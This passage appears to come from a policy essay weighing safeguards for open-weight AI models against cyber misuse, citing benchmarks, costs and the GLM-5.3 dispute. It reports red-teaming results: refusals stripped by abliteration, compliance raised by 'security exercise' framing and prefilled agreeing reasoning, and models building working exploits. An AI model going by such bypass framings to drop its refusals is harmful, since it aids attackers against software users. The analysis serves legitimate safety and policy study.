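The last gap would be the easiest to close, because the firm could test in an afternoon whether fine-tuning weakened the assistant's refusals. The firm is the only party that has both the finished assistant and a reason to care about the result. But as long as the assistant only books appointments, neither the AI Act nor any of the three state laws requires the firm to run that test.

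## What do open ecosystems gain and lose from stronger safeguards?

Optional safeguards that deployers can add place a fairly small burden on open-model users and mostly help people who mean well. Safeguards that could hinder attackers withhold knowledge or access, so defenders, researchers and small firms lose some of it too. The amount of loss worth accepting depends on what malicious users could do with a model, which changed quickly in cybersecurity during 2026.

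### How capable the open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, based on the release dates of models with similar ability. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The longer tests include a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

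CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks, where nothing in the request sounded malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. CAISI used only prompts and left the trained refusals in place, so it describes these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

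Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals when they studied the model in September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their figures. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April because it judged the model too dangerous, did so in 56. The difference of six could easily be due to chance.

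A separate test measured willingness in a simulated setting, with 50 trials per variant. GLM-5.3 complied in 64% of trials when told it was taking part in a security exercise, in 92% when the start of its reasoning was written for it as if it had already agreed, and in all of them after abliteration. The abliterated model still refused 2% to 12% of another set of clearly harmful requests, and its science scores hadn't dropped. Abliteration cost about $4,400 in computing, and Fasano and colleagues think an experienced team could do it for $1,200. Neither the 12% result for skill nor the 100% result for willingness is the chance that a real attack would succeed.

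The gap looks wider in CAISI's September assessment, in which, Vonk reports, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench and the best American model scored 100%. But CAISI gave partial credit, took the best of three attempts and compared GLM-5.3 with the strongest American result, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared it with a model from April. CAISI's overall estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind is consistent with both sets of scores.

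In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### Work that safeguards block

The clearest documented case of a safeguard hindering a defender is still the Hugging Face break-in, when commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. How often this happens is less clear. Anthropic's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch, but that figure includes both attackers and ordinary customers. It is also an average across all users, and someone who analyses malware for a living would be blocked far more often than someone who drafts letters.

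Developers can reduce this loss without publishing weights by vetting defenders and giving them a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June.

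Supporters of open models can also cite a large total. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Z.ai didn't release the weights until two weeks later, so both totals come from controlled access, and neither shows what defenders gain when everybody can download the model.

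A public release reaches people whom a vetting programme would miss or turn away. These could well include small security teams, but nobody has counted the flaws that such teams found and fixed because they had the weights. Axios notes that researchers without access to a restricted model can already find many of the same bugs, which reduces both the loss to excluded defenders and the gain to attackers who get access.

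Z.ai's own scores give some reason to think current open models suit defence better than attack. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Defenders mostly need to find vulnerabilities, and attackers mostly need to exploit them. However, defenders also have to fix what they find and persuade users to install the fix, while an attacker may need only one working exploit.

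The loss is easier to see for research on the models themselves. AISI points out that some safety research needs access to weights, including work by its own Model Transparency team. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, for example, required editing the weights to find out how easily others could. In July, CAISI measured the full abilities of closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but an ordinary university group can't arrange that for itself. Much of this research could use older or weaker open models, though. A lab studying how refusals work doesn't need the model that is best at hacking, but a lab studying how refusals change with a model's size or ability eventually will.

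Safeguards that users aren't told about may do more damage to research than visible ones. A researcher who sees a refusal can quickly switch models, but one who doesn't know that a safeguard has changed the output may publish a wrong result. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes anger in June over Anthropic's "silent safeguards on AI researchers".

### Adaptability, privacy and expense

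Thinking Machines argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their models directly. Most safeguards leave them free to do so. Refusal training and a separate guard model, for example, hardly affect whether the booking firm can fine-tune on its appointment calls. Tamper resistance can make fine-tuning harder, because the methods that slow an attacker's training have tended to either lower the model's general ability or slow everyone's training.

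Data filtering limits legitimate users less than it might seem to. A filtered model lacks dual-use biology that a vaccine laboratory legitimately needs, but the laboratory has the papers and the experts. It can put the papers in the prompt, which restored much of the missing performance in tests by O'Brien and colleagues. Attackers can get around the filter the same way, but this also lets honest specialists avoid most of the loss. A student without access to the papers would lose more.

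Monitoring is where privacy suffers. AISI counts private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, among the main benefits of open weights. For a sense of scale, Airbnb's customised Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. If Airbnb used a service that kept all traffic for 30 days, as Anthropic does for models of Fable's class, the service would hold this many at any time:

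80,000 × 30 = 2.4 million interactions

That measures exposure and doesn't show that anyone would misuse or leak the data. A deployer can avoid most of this exposure by running a guard model and keeping the logs on its own machines, but it then gives up what central monitoring does best, noticing one attacker working through many customers.

Safeguards would use up only part of the price advantage of open models. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are the developers' advertised prices, so a firm renting its own GPUs could pay more or less. Suppose a deployer spent 16% of its total computing on safety checks, the highest share OpenAI has reported for its safety reasoning in recent launches. GLM-5.2 would then cost:

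$6.12 / 0.84 ≈ $7.29 per task

That is still less than half the price of Opus 4.6. Staff time is the bigger problem for a small deployer, because much of it doesn't shrink with the number of customers. If testing and labelling cost $8,000 a year, a firm with 60,000 calls a year pays about 13 cents per call, while one with 60 million pays about a hundredth of a cent. A rule that made every deployer run a full set of tests would favour large companies. Hosts could spread the cost by testing once for many customers, although each fine-tuned version would still need some separate testing.

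### Dependence on a few companies

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports her view and adds that the eight top models on one leading ranking were all closed. Customers who depend on a provider can lose access to its model. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it for nearly three weeks, but a firm running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. According to AISI, providers can't change or deprecate an open-weight model once it is in use.

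But publishing weights spreads the use of models much more widely than the ability to make them. The booking firm can keep its copy of GLM-5.2 forever, but it depends on Z.ai or a handful of rivals for the next model. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI could end up in a few laboratories. People can't learn how to train a model from scratch from weights alone. The data and training recipes that Ai2 publishes are more useful for this, and developers can adopt stronger safeguards and still publish such materials for models that aren't dangerous.

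Strict safeguards might also push people towards models that have fewer. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order against Fable 5, and Lambert thinks it wanted to profit from the mood. In August Axios described Chinese laboratories pressing ahead with cyber training while some American ones slowed their releases over security concerns. These facts suggest a motive and an opportunity, but they don't show that customers moved because of safeguards, since GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper to run than its American rivals. Apart from single cases such as Hugging Face's, the effect has been argued for but not measured. Researchers could measure it by tracking customers before and after a provider tightened its filters, but the providers hold the necessary records.

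### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was released during a debate over whether open models with advanced hacking skills are too dangerous to release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model strengthened the case of both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. Anthropic's report in September led to a disagreement between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models.

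All three companies have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, points out Anthropic's financial interest but accepts that past a certain level of ability, the arguments for local control also serve attackers. CAISI reached a similar view of what the model can do, so the measurements don't depend on trusting Anthropic.

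Security firms were worried before GLM-5.3 appeared. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help. Travis Lanham of Armadin says an attacker can run it with "zero visibility to any provider or defender", and Roye Bass of Halcyon says criminals who used to buy malicious models or stolen account keys can now build their own tools. But Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware he saw in real use wasn't very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI at scale. He said this in June, and GLM-5.3 takes less skill to use. With less than an hour of attention from an Anthropic researcher over a day, it found unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that reads a visitor's files.

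Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is candid about how hard the evidence is to interpret. Earlier in the autumn he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, since little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points to a Firefox attack that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It worked on anyone who visited a malicious website, but a criminal would still have to set up the site and get people to visit it.

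October's disclosures don't settle the argument. A vulnerability that defenders disclose and repair is a success for them, and a rise in disclosures may be due to closed models as much as open ones. The useful evidence would be a count of actual break-ins that identified the tools used in each, but attackers who run a model privately leave little trace of which model they used.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, argues in *AI security has to be built in the open* that defenders need more openness. It says that open source gained acceptance by being observable, and that defenders should be able to inspect and adapt the whole system around an AI agent. This argument is convincing for the filters, permission rules and recovery tools, which are ordinary software that people can read. It is weaker for the model itself, because auditors with access to the weights have still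 missed hidden behaviours.

The Alliance has also proposed an exchange that would confidentially collect AI incidents and near misses, warn the parties affected and use repeated failures to develop shared protections. It could reach some companies that a developer has no record of, but it would help only those that joined. The proposal is still a draft open for comment.

Thinking Machines takes a middle position. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports and then reassess, since a model that is too risky today may become less so as defences improve. It acknowledges that defenders learn by using capable models, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages therefore have to move quickly. AISI's gap gives a rough limit on how long waiting is useful, because keeping a model private protects much less once an equally capable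 open model exists. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 by 28 August, so holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders a little under five months.

### Small additions that add up

That last point is the marginal-risk argument, which is sound for a single release decision. If Thinking Machines had kept Inkling private, people would still have had GLM-5.2. But, as Wallace and colleagues warned, small additions can accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A new model that scored 56% on ExploitBench in September would have been less than 2 points above GLM-5.3, which was already available, but almost 32 points above GLM-5.2, which was available in June. Two developers with equally capable models could even each justify publishing by pointing out that the other was about to do so.

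A benchmark can also miss part of what a release adds. If a new model scores the same as an existing one but costs a tenth as much to run, attackers can make ten times as many attempts for the same money. AISI estimated an even larger difference between two models, with a long simulated attack costing $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

If a model adds little risk because others already offer the same abilities, it also adds little of the benefit that comes from those abilities, though developers mention this less often. The case for releasing it then has to rest on other benefits, such as lower prices, better support for a language or one more independent supplier.

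One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date and limit the total increase in risk since then. This would stop the slow rise in risk, but it would be unfair to latecomers. If Z.ai's releases used up the allowance, Thinking Machines couldn't publish a model that added almost nothing, even though withholding it wouldn't reduce the risk. A limit makes sense only if it binds the companies that advance the frontier, and they are in different countries. It would also have to account for the fact that risk can fall as defenders repair software. A developer acting alone can at least compare its model with those available on the day of release and those available a year earlier, and report both results.

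### Who pays and who is protected

The table shows who bears most of the burden of each main option and how much the option helps when a deployer is willing to use safeguards, when a modifier damages them by accident, and when someone sets out to remove them.

| Option | Who bears most of the cost | Willing deployer | Accidental modifier | Person removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guard model and tests | Deployers, especially small ones | Helps | Helps if they use it | No effect |
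| Filtering of training data | The developer, and specialists in the missing subject | Helps a little | Helps, for the filtered subject | Slows those who lack the right texts |
| Tamper resistance added after training | Everyone who uses or fine-tunes the model | Little help | Depends on the method | Little effect so far |
| Hosted fine-tuning with monitoring | Customers, in privacy and freedom | Helps | Helps most | Works only while the weights stay with the host |
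| Short delay before release | The developer and waiting users | Helps if others patch their software in time | The same | Postpones misuse |
| Vetted access and no release | Defenders, researchers and firms that don't qualify | Helps those admitted | The host can test their changes | Protects until an equal open model appears |
| Removing stripped models from repositories | Researchers who use them | No effect | Prevents an unwitting download | Stops people who can't strip a model themselves |

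In the top row, the people who pay for a safeguard are largely the people who benefit from it. A dental clinic that pays for a filter gets a safer assistant, so the main policy problem is making the filter cheap enough. Further down, safeguards burden some people and benefit others. An independent security researcher who fails to qualify for Mythos loses a useful tool, while the restriction protects millions of people who have never heard of it. The researcher has good reason to object even if the restriction does more good than harm overall.

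The balance of gains and losses also differs by subject. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to produce a dangerous virus, and most of those who do work in institutions that can supply their own texts, so filtering it out of training data causes a small group modest inconvenience. Cybersecurity is much harder, because every organisation with a computer needs defending and the defender's skills overlap with the attacker's. Vetting could burden defenders less if developers admitted small teams quickly and at low cost, but each new account needs monitoring and might belong to an attacker.
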